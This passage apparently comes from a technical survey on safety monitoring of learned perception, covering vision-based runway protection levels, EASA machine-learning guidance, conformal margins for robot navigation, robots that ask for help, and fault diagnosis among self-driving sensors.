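| 5 | 6 (position and orientation) | 4 | 2 | detection and, in principle, exclusion |
| 4 | 3 (position only) | 5 | 3 | detection and, in principle, exclusion |

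The last row applies if another instrument supplies the aircraft's orientation. The count is a minimum, and poorly placed keypoints may still leave a fault ambiguous. The team has left fault exclusion to future work, so for now the system can only discard the whole image. Losing one image matters little if the next is sound. If the alarms continue, the crew has to rely on other instruments or break off the approach.

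The number of measurements also limits which faults a protection level can cover. To cover every possible error in a set of keypoints, the system must be able to determine the pose from the others. Four corners give eight measurements for six unknowns, so the system can allow for only one faulty corner at a time. But when the network misplaces the far end of a runway, it moves two corners. The 2025 test caught this mistake because the error changed the runway's proportions. Two corners can be wrong in four independent ways, since each can move horizontally and vertically, and with only two spare measurements, some combinations of errors look exactly like a different pose.

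### Deriving the protection level

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the pose error could be even when the residual test has passed. Near the estimated pose, a small movement of the aircraft shifts each corner in the image by a nearly proportional amount. The paper treats this relationship as exactly proportional and divides every pixel coordinate by its standard deviation. The measurements then have the same mathematical form as those of a satellite receiver.

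As in the satellite case, part of any fault looks like a movement of the aircraft and shifts the estimated pose, while the rest remains in the residual. The slope *g* is the pose error a fault causes per unit of residual, like the 0.224 metres in the five-sensor example.

A satellite fault changes a single distance, so each satellite has one slope. A runway corner can be displaced in any direction across the image, and some directions cause a larger estimation error than others for the same residual. Bruvik and colleagues use a formula to find the worst direction for each corner, then take the largest slope among the corners. They repeat this for each position coordinate and each angle.

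The next step is to find the largest fault that the test could plausibly miss. In the simulations, the permitted integrity risk is 1 in 100,000, and half of it, or 5 in a million, is reserved for faults. Each corner is assumed to be faulty with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the chance of a single fault among four corners is about 4 in 10,000. Dividing the risk reserved for faults by this chance gives a permitted missed-detection rate of 1 in 80. With the alarm threshold at a residual length of √23.0, or 4.80, a fault that contributes a length of about 7.0 would go undetected at that rate.

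The other half of the risk covers ordinary noise. A normally distributed error exceeds 4.56 standard deviations in either direction about 5 times in a million. Adding the two parts gives

protection level = 7.0 × *g* + 4.56 × *σ*,

where *σ* is now the standard deviation of the coordinate in question, such as the distance along the runway. The first term is the worst-case slope times the largest undetected fault, and the second is the allowance for noise.

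The aircraft may use the pose only while every protection level is within its alert limit.

Conformal prediction can also bound keypoint errors without assuming the errors are normally distributed, but existing conformal bounds do not allocate risk among fault hypotheses.

### How large the bounds are

Bruvik and colleagues simulated a runway 3 km long and 50 metres wide, and a camera with 4,000 × 3,000 pixels. They gave each pixel coordinate independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 pixel. At 2 km from the runway, on a normal three-degree descent, the four corners gave these protection levels:

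| Direction | Orientation unknown | Orientation known |
|---|---|---|
| Along the track | over 700 m | under 140 m |
| Sideways and vertical | 24 to 52 m | about 2.5 m sideways and 6 m vertically |

The distance along the track is hard to measure because the camera sees the runway almost end-on. With this camera at 1 km, moving the far end of the runway by 184 metres would shift its corners by only about five pixels. When the aircraft moves forward, the corners also shift in almost the same way as when its pitch changes, so the two are easy to confuse when a solver has to find both.

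An error in the aircraft's estimated position along the track also affects the height at which it should be flying. On a three-degree descent, the correct height changes by about 37 metres over 700 metres of travel, which is more than the 35-metre vertical alert limit for an LPV-200 approach. When the aircraft's orientation is known, the sideways and vertical protection levels are well inside the LPV-200 limits, but the along-track level may still exceed the horizontal limit of 40 metres.

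The improvement assumes that the supplied orientation is exact. One pixel in the simulated camera spans less than a hundredth of a degree, so a pitch error of a tenth of a degree, from the instrument or a slightly shifted camera mount, would move every corner by about 13 pixels. A real system would have to include that uncertainty, and its protection levels would lie between the two columns.

Using more keypoints also lowers the protection level. At 1 km, with the orientation unknown, the protection level along the track fell from over 400 metres with four corners to about 32 metres with 20 keypoints and under 26 metres with 30. The noise term shrinks with the square root of the number of keypoints, and the fault term shrinks faster. Quadrupling the number of keypoints halves the noise term and reduces the fault term to about 35% of its original value. One bad keypoint has less influence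 among many good ones, although it is harder to detect among their combined noise.

These rules describe larger sets of keypoints and explain only part of the drop. Under them, going from four keypoints to 30 would reduce the noise term by a factor of 2.7 and the fault term by a factor of 4.5, but the protection level fell by a factor of more than 15. Most of the benefit comes from using more than the four corners, which provide only two spare measurements.

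Two features of this simulation probably make the result better than it would be in practice. The camera is 150 metres high at a distance of 1 km, which is nearly three times as steep as a normal approach and gives a better view of the runway's length. The simulation also places the extra keypoints along the runway's edges and gives them the same noise as the corners in both directions, but a network would have difficulty locating a point along a plain painted edge without distinct features such as lights or markings.

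### What the bounds assume

The fault probability of 1 in 10,000 per keypoint is an assumption. Bruvik and colleagues point out that satellite operators have years of monitoring data to support their fault rates, while nobody has comparable statistics for keypoint networks. The 2025 validation set contains 5,044 corners. Even if the network had made no gross errors, this would show with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 1 in 1,700. Confirming 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 independent corners without a fault, and corners from the same image or approach are not independent.

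A somewhat higher fault rate would hardly change the protection level at first. But it would also make two corners more likely to fail together, which a four-corner system cannot cover. At 1 in 1,000 per corner, these double faults would use up about 60% of the permitted risk. Above roughly 1 in 775, they would use up all of it, and no protection level would exist.

That calculation still treats faults in different corners as independent. If the network misplaces the whole far end of a runway once in 10,000 images, both far corners are wrong with probability 1 in 10,000, not the 1 in 100 million that independence would give. The higher figure is ten times the entire permitted risk. A sound calculation for this system would treat the loss of a runway end or edge as a separate fault hypothesis, as advanced RAIM does with the loss of a constellation. It would also need enough unaffected keypoints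 to find the pose.

The bounds also depend on the tails of the error distribution. The simulated integrity risk of 1 in 100,000 is 50 times the LPV-200 limit. Under the same assumptions, meeting that limit would raise the four-corner protection level by only about a fifth, because a normal distribution has very thin tails. The 2025 experiment showed that the network's ordinary errors are close to normal, but 1,261 images are too few to measure how often it makes an error of five standard deviations.

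The method also assumes that corners shift in proportion to the aircraft's movement, which is accurate for small movements but less so when the bounds are large. A bound of 700 metres at a distance of 2 km is about a third of the way to the runway, too far for the assumption to hold. A bound that large shows that the geometry is poor, but it isn't a precise limit.

Finally, the test can miss errors that the keypoints share. Valentin and colleagues note that their monitor works less well as pixel errors become more correlated, and that perfectly correlated errors can leave no residual. As with satellites, the dangerous combinations of errors are those that look like a real movement. If an airport has two parallel runways of the same size, side by side, and the network marks the corners of the wrong one, all four corners fit together perfectly and the computed position is off by the distance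 between the runways. A mistake in the database can also leave no residual. If the database lists a runway as 10% too long and 10% too wide, the aircraft will appear to be 10% farther away.

More keypoints from the same network would not solve this, and correlation reduces their benefit even in ordinary conditions. The method can account for correlations of known size, but someone has to measure them first, including in fog, glare and rain, where they are likely to be strongest.

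Bruvik and colleagues report the size of the protection levels in simulation, but they have not yet tested on real images how often the true error stays within them. The runway bounds are therefore only candidate protection levels by the standard that Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Dead Reckoning*, where they discuss locating cars in tunnels. Under that standard, a computed bound remains a candidate until tests have shown how often it covers the error, how often the system reports itself safe when it is not, and how quickly it gives a warning.

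### What European aviation guidance asks for

The March 2024 concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* sets out what EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects of machine learning in aircraft. One of the paper's worked examples is a camera-based landing aid that the company Daedalean developed for small aircraft. The system gives the pilot the aircraft's position relative to the runway and its deviation from the glide path, with an uncertainty and a validity flag for each output. It is meant for daytime flights in good visibility, so the pilot can look out of the window if the system withdraws its guidance.

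The concept paper sets objectives for monitoring during operation. The system should report a confidence level for its output and monitor whether that level stays within a specified range. It should also monitor whether its outputs meet the specified performance and whether its inputs are within the conditions for which the developer has shown that the model works. It should record the results of these checks.

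In the Stanford and Airbus method, the predicted standard deviations express confidence, the residual test checks the outputs against each other, and the comparison with the alert limit determines whether the uncertainty is acceptable. The method does not check the inputs directly, which is a significant gap because the standard deviations are only reliable on images similar to the training data. An unfamiliar scene could produce confident errors that are consistent with each other. EASA acknowledges that checking inputs is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings, and suggests a separate detector for inputs unlike the training data.

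Other guidance in the concept paper applies to the assumptions behind the protection level. Where a safety case needs numbers, the developer's performance figures should give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure occurs. A rate of 1 in 10,000 chosen for a simulation would not meet that requirement. If a design relies on redundant components, the developer should check that their errors are uncorrelated. Developers should also collect in-service data to check that their design assumptions still hold.

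The objectives do not specify a protection level, a false-alarm rate or a time to alert. The developer has to derive these from the safety assessment of the particular aircraft function. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the framework gives limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into requirements for the learned component. EASA currently does not accept machine learning in components that need either of the two strictest levels of development assurance, which would probably rule out relying on such a network alone for an automatic landing in fog.

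The concept paper is not binding. EASA's summary for a conference of aviation authorities (2026) lists a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, published in November 2025, and a proposed third issue of the concept paper, published in June 2026. The consultation on the third issue closed in August. According to EASA's announcement (2026), the third issue extends the guidance to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. There may then be no pilot to look out of the window after a monitor raises an alarm. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026) reports that the third issue also allows for off-the-shelf models, such as large language models, within strict limits on how critical their function may be.

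### What a vision-language model would need

The protection-level calculation needs only a position and a standard deviation for each keypoint, so it does not depend on the network's design. A VLM that could point to the four corners of a runway, or of a table of known size, could in principle replace the network that Valentin and colleagues trained. The bound would be valid under the same conditions.

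First, the VLM would have to give more measurements than there are unknowns. If a robot queries it for the distance to a cup and receives one number, the robot has nothing to check that number against. Repeating the query adds a number but little independent evidence, as the consistent but wrong distances reported by Bhat and Yamasaki show. Querying for the positions of eight points on the cup would be more useful, because the points have to fit the shape of a real cup.

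That check requires known geometry. Runways have surveyed coordinates, and a factory may have exact models of the parts that its robots handle. Most homes have neither, and a robot that estimates an object's shape from the same image adds unknowns that use up the spare measurements. Where the shapes are known, the check can also catch some wrong labels. If a model labels a soup can as a bottle of salad dressing, the can's outline will not fit the bottle's shape. But the check cannot distinguish between two bottles that have the same shape and different contents.

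The errors also need to be calibrated for each output, including how they vary together and how often gross faults occur. The runway network learned its standard deviations from about 10,000 labelled images of one kind of scene. A general-purpose VLM usually gives no standard deviation for a point in an image, and the confidence it does give can be badly wrong under distribution shift, as in Ferdous's darkened photographs. An engineer could calibrate a VLM for one task in one setting, much as the Stanford and Airbus team did for the runway network. That calibration would not carry over to other tasks, and handling many tasks is the main reason to use a VLM.

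Many questions that robots ask VLMs, such as "Is the cement wet?", have no geometric answer. There are no surveyed coordinates to compare the answer with, no residual in pixels, and no standard deviation to describe how far "dry" is from the truth. A monitor for such answers needs another source of redundancy, such as a different sensor, and someone still has to establish how often both sources are wrong together.

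## Obstacles and object labels: planning with calibrated perception error

The runway monitor depends on surveyed corners, and a robot crossing a living room has no survey. But an engineer can measure the robot's perception error in similar rooms beforehand and make the robot keep that much extra distance from whatever it detects. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this with a statistical guarantee.

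### How much to enlarge a box

The robot uses 3DETR, a pre-trained network that takes 3D points from a depth camera and draws a box around each object. To calibrate it, the team simulated 400 rooms, each 8 metres square with one to five chairs, and compared the predicted boxes with the real chairs from 2,000 sampled positions. A room's score is the smallest margin that, when added to every side of every box, makes the boxes cover all the visible chairs from every sampled position, so one bad viewpoint is enough to make the score high.

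Conformal prediction turns the 400 scores into a single margin. To cover 85% of new rooms, the standard rule takes the 341st smallest score, but it guarantees 85% only on average over calibration sets. Dixit and colleagues therefore used a stricter rule, which takes about the 357th smallest score and gives 99% confidence of reaching 85% with their own calibration set. This gave a margin of 0.75 metres.

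The team scored each room by its worst viewpoint because enlarging the boxes changes the robot's route and therefore its viewpoints, so a margin calibrated on the old route may not hold on the new one. For comparison, the team also calibrated a second margin, of only 0.05 metres, on errors averaged over positions. In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot with this smaller margin marked part of a chair as free space in 54% and hit something in 14%. With the larger margin, it did neither in any room.

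Boxes that extend 0.75 metres beyond every chair would soon fill a small room. To recover space, the robot combines views and treats a spot as occupied only if it lies inside an enlarged box in every view so far. If the margin is large enough for the room, a real chair lies inside the boxes in every view, so this step never removes it. The planner then routes the robot only through space known to be free, and rejects any movement that would make a collision unavoidable.

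### What the margin costs

This design applies the margin all the time and has no alarm. The margin can lengthen the robot's route or block it. In simulation, the robot reached its goal in slightly fewer of the rooms with the margin than with uncorrected boxes. These effects grow quickly when calibration data are scarce. One experiment split roughly 400 rooms between retraining the network and calibrating it. With 200 rooms for each, the margin was 0.64 metres and the robot reached the goal in 94% of tests. With 300 rooms for retraining and 100 for calibration, the margin grew to 0.93 metres and the success rate fell to 76%.

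Dixit and colleagues then put the system on a four-legged robot and tested it in 30 real arrangements of chairs. The robot avoided collisions in 90% of the runs, compared with half when it used the smaller margin, and its successful paths were about the same length with either margin. Some arrangements had gaps 1.8 metres wide, which the enlarged boxes narrowed to about 0.4 metres.

The 90% success rate is consistent with the guaranteed 85% but doesn't confirm it, because 27 successes in 30 runs fit any true rate from about 73% to 98%. The real rooms also held four to eight chairs, more than the calibration rooms, so they were not strictly the same kind of room. The guarantee assumes that nothing in the room moves. Even when it holds, it allows collisions in up to 15 of every 100 rooms.

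### Later work on margins

Much of the later work aims to waste less free space. *SCORE* (2026) fits regions to the obstacle's shape, because boxes and other convex shapes take up free space around irregular obstacles. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) encloses obstacles in calibrated ellipsoids and passes them to a safety controller. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) extends the approach to moving obstacles. Prediction error grows with time because an obstacle may turn or change speed, so the planner uses a separate margin for each future time step.

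A single margin also fits poorly when conditions vary. *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception* (2025) replaces the single threshold with scores that depend on the context, and tests them with simulated faults such as a laser scanner that misses 18.8% of glass. *KEPT* (Kim and Kim, 2026) adjusts the margin for vehicles in smoky tunnels. In each direction, the system compares the share of laser pulses that come back with the share its map predicts, then picks one of four margins. The target was to cover 90% of unsafe map cells. On recordings from a ground robot in smoke, one margin for all conditions covered 87.3% in the foggiest quarter of the data and 91.3% in the clearest. Separate margins covered 90.0% overall and came close to the target in each class.

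Planners often add their own safety buffer to the calibrated margin, and the two together can completely block a narrow tunnel. Kim and Kim replaced this second buffer with a requirement that the drone always be able to brake before the keep-out zone. In 189 paired simulated cases, their drone entered the zone in 8 flights and reached the goal in 132, compared with 27 and 126 for the usual design. The difference in goals reached could be due to chance. In clear air with the wider of two zones, their drone reached the goal in only 28 flights, compared with 41 for the usual design, largely because the planner rejected every route from some starting positions. The flights used keep-out zones prepared in advance, so they tested the planner more than the perception.

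The guarantee in *KEPT* applies to a single map cell, which is much weaker than a guarantee for a whole flight. If a flight involves 1,000 checks, each would need a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 for the sum to stay within 10%. Errors can also be more common along the route than in the map as a whole, because a planner looks for cells that appear free, including those the map wrongly shows as free. Dixit and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring whole rooms from a fixed set of positions.

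### Acting on the riskiest state that fits the reading

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, allow for error in a car's estimates of its distance to the vehicle ahead, its offset from the lane centre and its heading. They use a perception contract, which specifies all the readings that the perception system might produce for each true state. The controller uses the contract to find every true state that could have produced a given reading, and acts as if the riskiest of them were real. For example, if the camera puts the vehicle ahead at 30 metres and the contract allows a true distance of 22 to 35 metres, the car brakes as if the distance were 22 metres.

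They prove that the car will never leave a chosen set of safe states if three conditions hold. First, the controller must be able to keep the car in that set when perception is perfect. Second, the perception system must conform to the contract, meaning that the true state is always among those the contract gives for the reading. Third, any action that keeps the car safe in a riskier state must also keep it safe in a less risky one.

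The proof covers one time step, and the same argument applies to each later step. The true state is one of the candidates, so the riskiest candidate is at least as risky as the true state. The controller picks an action that would keep the car safe in the riskiest candidate state, and by the last condition the same action keeps the car safe in the true state.

That last condition suits braking better than steering. Braking hard enough to stop within 22 metres is also enough to stop within 30. But if the candidates include a car at the left edge of its lane and one at the right edge, steering right brings the first back toward the centre and sends the second out of the lane. Miao and colleagues measure lane risk by distance from the centre, which doesn't distinguish the two sides. They chose the weights in their risk measure by trial to satisfy the condition.

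The tests used a driving simulator with three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers, for 54 scenarios in all. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With two standard networks for detecting vehicles and lanes, it was safe only in the nine clear-weather scenarios. The correction made 33 of the other 45 scenarios safe (73%), and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception.

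Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to true states outside the contract. They built the contract by training a network on about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states to return a range of possible states for each reading. On test data, the true state fell within the range 91.2% of the time. The theorem requires 100% and gives no collision rate for anything less.

How well the correction worked depended heavily on the steering controller. It made all 15 unsafe scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and only 6 with the third, although the networks and the weather were the same. The training data came from runs with a safe controller. A car under a different controller passes through different states, so the weaker results may be another case of a calibration that fails on a new route.

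*Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Yan, Kashima and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reasoning to track drones near no-fly zones when an attacker may be falsifying position readings. A reading that passes the integrity test may still contain a bias, so the method calculates the risk of intrusion for every bias that fits the data and reports the highest. This works only if there is a physical limit on the size of the bias. Without one, some bias could explain any reading, and the reading would not affect the calculated risk.

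### Sets of labels in place of a margin

Keeping a larger distance from obstacles does not help a robot that mistakes wet cement for pavement. For label errors like this, conformal prediction can provide a set of possible labels. An engineer collects examples with known labels and records the model's confidence in each correct label. These records determine a cut-off, and the set for a new image includes every label whose confidence is above it. At a 90% setting, the set contains the correct label for at least 90% of new images of the same kind. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) computes such a set for each cell of a map, and its planner uses the sets to choose paths.

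A set of labels can serve as a protection level. The counterpart of the alert limit is then whether the same action is acceptable for every label in the set. If a robot only has to drive around an object, a set containing "chair" and "stool" is good enough. But if the set contains "pavement" and "wet cement", driving over the ground is acceptable for only one of the labels. The robot can then treat the ground as cement, which is the cautious choice under a perception contract, look again, or ask someone.

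KnowNo, an early method for deciding when a robot should ask for help, builds a set of plausible next steps. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model is then asked which of the five lettered options is right, and the probability it assigns to each letter is used as the confidence in that option. Options stay in the set if their confidence meets a cut-off calculated from 400 labelled examples. The robot carries out the step if only one is left and asks a person to choose if there are several.

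For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each calibration example by the lowest confidence assigned to any of its correct steps. The guarantee then covers the whole task, which separate guarantees for each step would not.

The method met its targets for choosing plans, but the robots asked for help often:

| Task | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Completed without help | How often the robot asked |
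|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food on a table | 75% | 76% | 74% | 38% | 58% of steps, 92% of runs |
| Handling objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 51% | 67% of runs |

In the kitchen, 87% of plans were right but the robot completed only 76% of tasks, because it can fail to carry out a correct plan. The robot asked for help in 67% of runs, but the model's first choice was wrong in only 38%. It therefore asked in at least 29% of runs when the first choice was already right, which makes the false-alarm rate at least nearly half of the runs that needed no help. Some of those questions were still reasonable, since the instructions were deliberately ambiguous and a correct first choice could be luck.

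The guarantee still holds with a worse model, but the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which tended to favour the last two letters regardless of what they stood for, the share of correct plans stayed at 87% and the rate of asking rose to 86%.

The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the language model accurately describes the scene. If an object detector labels the metal bowl as plastic, the set may contain only one plan, in which case the robot will put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking.

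### Separating what the robot sees from what it decides

*Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses that gap by scoring perception separately. The system uses LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model, to plan for a vehicle. One score estimates the probability that the model has identified the objects correctly, and the other estimates the probability that its plan follows the rules. A low perception score calls for a different response than a low planning score. If a shadow hides a pedestrian, another picture may help. In one scene, the instruction was to turn right at a stop sign, but there was no stop sign and people were crossing. The original model planned to turn anyway, and a clearer picture would not have corrected that.

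The perception score was calibrated on 542 simulated images containing about 3,000 objects. If the score is below 0.7, the vehicle turns its camera, switches to another camera, or waits, and then takes a new picture. The decision score was calibrated on 400 simulated images, using software that checks each plan against ten formal traffic rules, such as waiting for pedestrians. That check is too slow to run for every plan on the road, so the vehicle carries out a plan only if its calibrated decision score is at least 0.7.

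In 50 test scenes, 4 plans broke a rule. All 4 scored below the threshold of 0.7, so applying it reduced violations from 8% to zero. Four bad plans are too few to establish a missed-detection rate, and Bhatt and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the good plans. Most of the improvement came earlier, from retraining the model, which raised the average probability of following the rules on the same scenes from 0.32 to 0.96.

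A stricter threshold requires more pictures:

| Threshold for both scores | Objects identified correctly | Extra looks on average | Probability of following the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 3.6 | 0.98 |

Bhatt and colleagues describe the perception score as a lower bound on the probability of a correct label. In the table, accuracy is above the threshold each time. But conformal prediction guarantees a rate that the engineer fixes in advance, averaged over images. Here the software calculates a new rate for each image from the model's confidence, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also doesn't cover taking pictures until one passes, because every extra picture is another chance for a confident mistake to get through. The score is better treated as a useful estimate than as a lower bound.

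The method also assumes that simulated and real images follow the same distribution. As evidence, Bhatt and colleagues show that the model's confidence in its correct answers is distributed similarly in both. This comparison omits the model's wrong answers, including the confident ones that a monitor is meant to catch.

### How small a risk calibration can certify

With *n* calibration runs, conformal prediction cannot guarantee a risk below 1/(*n* + 1). If the permitted risk is smaller than that, the usual rule sets the threshold at the score in position *n* + 1, which does not exist. Dixit and colleagues' formula then sets the threshold to infinity.

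The limit exists because the next run, if it is of the same kind as the *n* earlier ones, has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of being the worst of them all, and we cannot tell from past data how bad it would be. An infinite threshold would satisfy the guarantee, but the enlarged boxes would fill the room, so the robot would never move. A set of labels would include every label, so the robot would always ask.

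The minimum is higher if the engineer also wants 99% confidence in the particular calibration set, as Dixit and colleagues and Ren and colleagues do:

| Permitted risk | Fewest runs, on average over calibration sets | Fewest runs, with 99% confidence in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | 29 |
| 1% | 99 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | about 460,000 |
| 2 in 10 million (LPV-200) | 4,999,999 | about 23 million |

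At these minimum sizes, the threshold is the worst score in the calibration set, so one unusual run can make the margin too large to be useful. A practical system needs several times as many calibration runs.

Labelling 400 examples took Ren and colleagues about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones. At that pace, 99,999 examples would take about 375 and 1,000 hours respectively. A company could do that once, but it might have to start again after each change to the model, the camera or the kind of building.

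Splitting runs into smaller pieces doesn't avoid the limit. Dixit and colleagues' 400 rooms provide 800,000 viewpoints, but viewpoints in the same room show the same chairs, so their perception errors tend to occur together. For a guarantee about new rooms, the 800,000 viewpoints count as 400 examples.

### Compared with a protection level

Satellite navigation doesn't establish its tiny risks by counting failures in test runs either. In *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed protection levels for a car in Hong Kong with a permitted risk of 1 in 10 million. On two drives, the true error stayed within the protection level at all 2,551 moments when the system gave a valid one. But the errors changed so slowly that each drive amounted to only 9 to 44 independent samples, depending on the drive and on whether the error was horizontal or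 vertical. With no failures in *n* independent samples, the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which here is between 7% and 32%.

The figure of 1 in 10 million comes from assumptions about how often satellites fail and how their errors are distributed. Conformal prediction needs no such assumptions, but it can certify only risks large enough to show up in the calibration data. *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) takes an intermediate approach. It trains a model to predict the full distribution of a camera's position error and reads the protection level from the distribution's tails. This gives a protection level for any risk, however small, but very small risks depend on the far tails, where the model has the least data to learn from.

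A protection level includes an allowance for every fault on its list, even a very rare one, while a conformal margin covers only a share of all runs and may include no allowance for a rare fault. If a smeared lens ruins perception in one room in 100, an 85% conformal guarantee can hold even if the robot hits something in every such room.

Conformal calibration can catch common-cause faults, the shared errors that a residual test can miss, because it compares the detector's output with ground truth. A detector that misses a certain chair from every angle gets a bad score for that room, even if its views agree. This works only for faults that appear in the calibration rooms. During deployment, the robot has no ground truth, and the method does not detect when a building differs from those rooms.

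The systems also differ in what they do when the bound is too large. In the narrow streets of Hu and colleagues' second drive, the horizontal protection level was within the 15-metre alert limit only 21% of the time, and their system declared the position unavailable the rest of the time. Some robot planners relax the bound instead. According to Kim and Kim, the planner that uses label sets on a map falls back to the highest confidence level at which a path exists, which gives a weaker guarantee than the operator asked for.

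## Self-driving cars: finding which part of a perception system is at fault

A self-driving car usually has several sensors that view the same scene, often including radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) as well as cameras. If the radar reports an obstacle ahead and the camera does not, at least one of them is wrong, and the right response depends on which. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes a method for identifying what is at fault while the car is driving. The MIT team presented it at the AAAI conference in 2024. The method is roughly analogous to fault exclusion in a satellite receiver.

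### From failed tests to a faulty sensor

The method describes perception as a network of modules, such as the camera's object detector, and outputs, such as the detector's list of obstacles. Each module and output has known failure modes, such as missing an obstacle or putting it in the wrong place. Consistency tests compare pairs of outputs. A diagnostic graph links each test to the failure modes that could make it fail, so the pattern of passes and failures narrows down what has gone wrong.

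Suppose a car has camera, lidar and radar obstacle detectors. Each pair of detectors has a test that fails if only one of them reports an obstacle. A pedestrian steps into the road.

| What happens | Camera–lidar test | Camera–radar test | Lidar–radar test | Explanation with the fewest faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three see the pedestrian | pass | pass | pass | no fault |
| The camera misses the pedestrian | fail | fail | pass | camera |
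| The camera and lidar both miss | pass | fail | fail | radar |
| All three miss | pass | pass | pass | no fault |

In the second row, one faulty camera explains all three results. The alternative explanation requires two faults, with the lidar and radar both detecting a pedestrian who isn't there. A method that chooses the explanation with the fewest faults identifies the camera as faulty, and the car can continue with the lidar and radar.

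In the third row, the same reasoning blames the radar. If the car then excludes the radar, it discards the only correct detection.

Two errors are less dangerous when they differ. If the camera puts an obstacle at 20 metres, the lidar at 30 and the radar, correctly, at 40, all three tests fail. The failures show that at least two detectors are wrong, but not which two.

### How many faults the tests can identify

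Antonante and colleagues call a system *κ*-diagnosable if the test results always identify the active failure modes correctly, as long as no more than *κ* are active. They take the conditions from research on multiprocessor computers. Assume that each test covers two failure modes and always fails when exactly one of them is active, but may pass when both are. A system with *N* failure modes is then *κ*-diagnosable if it meets three conditions:

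- *N* is at least 2*κ* + 1.
- Each failure mode is covered by at least *κ* tests.
- For every whole number *q* from 0 to *κ* − 1, any group of *N* − 2*κ* + *q* failure modes shares tests with more than *q* failure modes outside the group.

The last condition rules out systems in which some outputs have too few links to the rest. If every pair of outputs has a test, only the first condition matters, and it amounts to a majority rule. Three detectors are enough to identify one fault, but two faults require five.

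The guarantee also depends on how reliable the tests are. The team monitored a system with four sources: the three detectors and a fusion module that combines their results. Up to five active failure modes can be identified if a test always fails when either output is wrong. The limit drops to three if a test may pass when both are wrong, and to zero if it may pass whenever anything is wrong. Because a faulty detector and its faulty output count as separate failure modes, a limit of five covers two faulty sources and a limit of three covers only one.

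### Three ways to search for the fault

The deterministic algorithm looks for the smallest set of failure modes that accounts for every failed test. It also treats a module as faulty if its output is faulty. In their experiments, Antonante and colleagues ran it with the weakest assumption about the tests, under which a passed test carries no information. The limit is zero under that assumption, so the results have no guarantee.

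The probabilistic algorithm uses a factor graph to combine how often each fault occurs with how often each test detects it or raises a false alarm. It then searches for the most probable set of faults, which may mean treating a failed test as a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that the camera misses 5% of pedestrians, the lidar misses 2%, and the radar is wrong 1% of the time. The lidar also reports a pedestrian who isn't there 2% of the time. In the second row of the table, a camera fault is then about 250 times as probable as a joint fault in the lidar and radar. If every radar error coincided with a lidar error, the ratio would fall to about 5.

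The team's standard formula for a test multiplies the chances of missing each fault, so it doesn't allow for this kind of coincidence. By this formula, a test that misses each fault one time in ten should pass only 1% of the time when both outputs are wrong. But if two detectors miss the same pedestrian, the test would pass every time. The framework permits other formulas, and a designer who expects common-cause faults would need one.

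The third approach trains a graph neural network on examples with known faults. Every failure mode and test result becomes a node. Nodes exchange information with their neighbours over several rounds, and the network then classifies each failure mode as active or inactive.

### What the monitor caught in a driving simulator

The researchers tested this in a simulator on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Their 18 tests compared every pair of the four sources for missing or extra obstacles, position differences of at least 2.5 metres, and different object classes. The ten scenarios included an overturned truck, a hidden pedestrian and two turkeys on the road. Running the tests every 0.3 seconds produced 1,650 samples, of which 165 served as the test set.

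The table shows how often each method judged a failure mode correctly:

| Method | All | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Blame the less reliable sensor, by a fixed ranking | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Fewest faults | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Blame both outputs in any failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% |

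These accuracy percentages make every method look better than it is, because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. A monitor that never reported a fault would have scored about 92.6% on outputs. The factor graph found 67% of the output faults, and 85% of the faults it reported were real. Combined with its accuracy, those figures imply that it found 98 of 146 faults and wrongly reported 17 over the 165 checks.

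The factor graph is useful because it identifies the fault, and it runs in less than a millisecond. It was no better at deciding only whether some output was wrong, which it got right in 88.5% of checks, compared with 89.1% for a rule that raises an alarm whenever any test fails.

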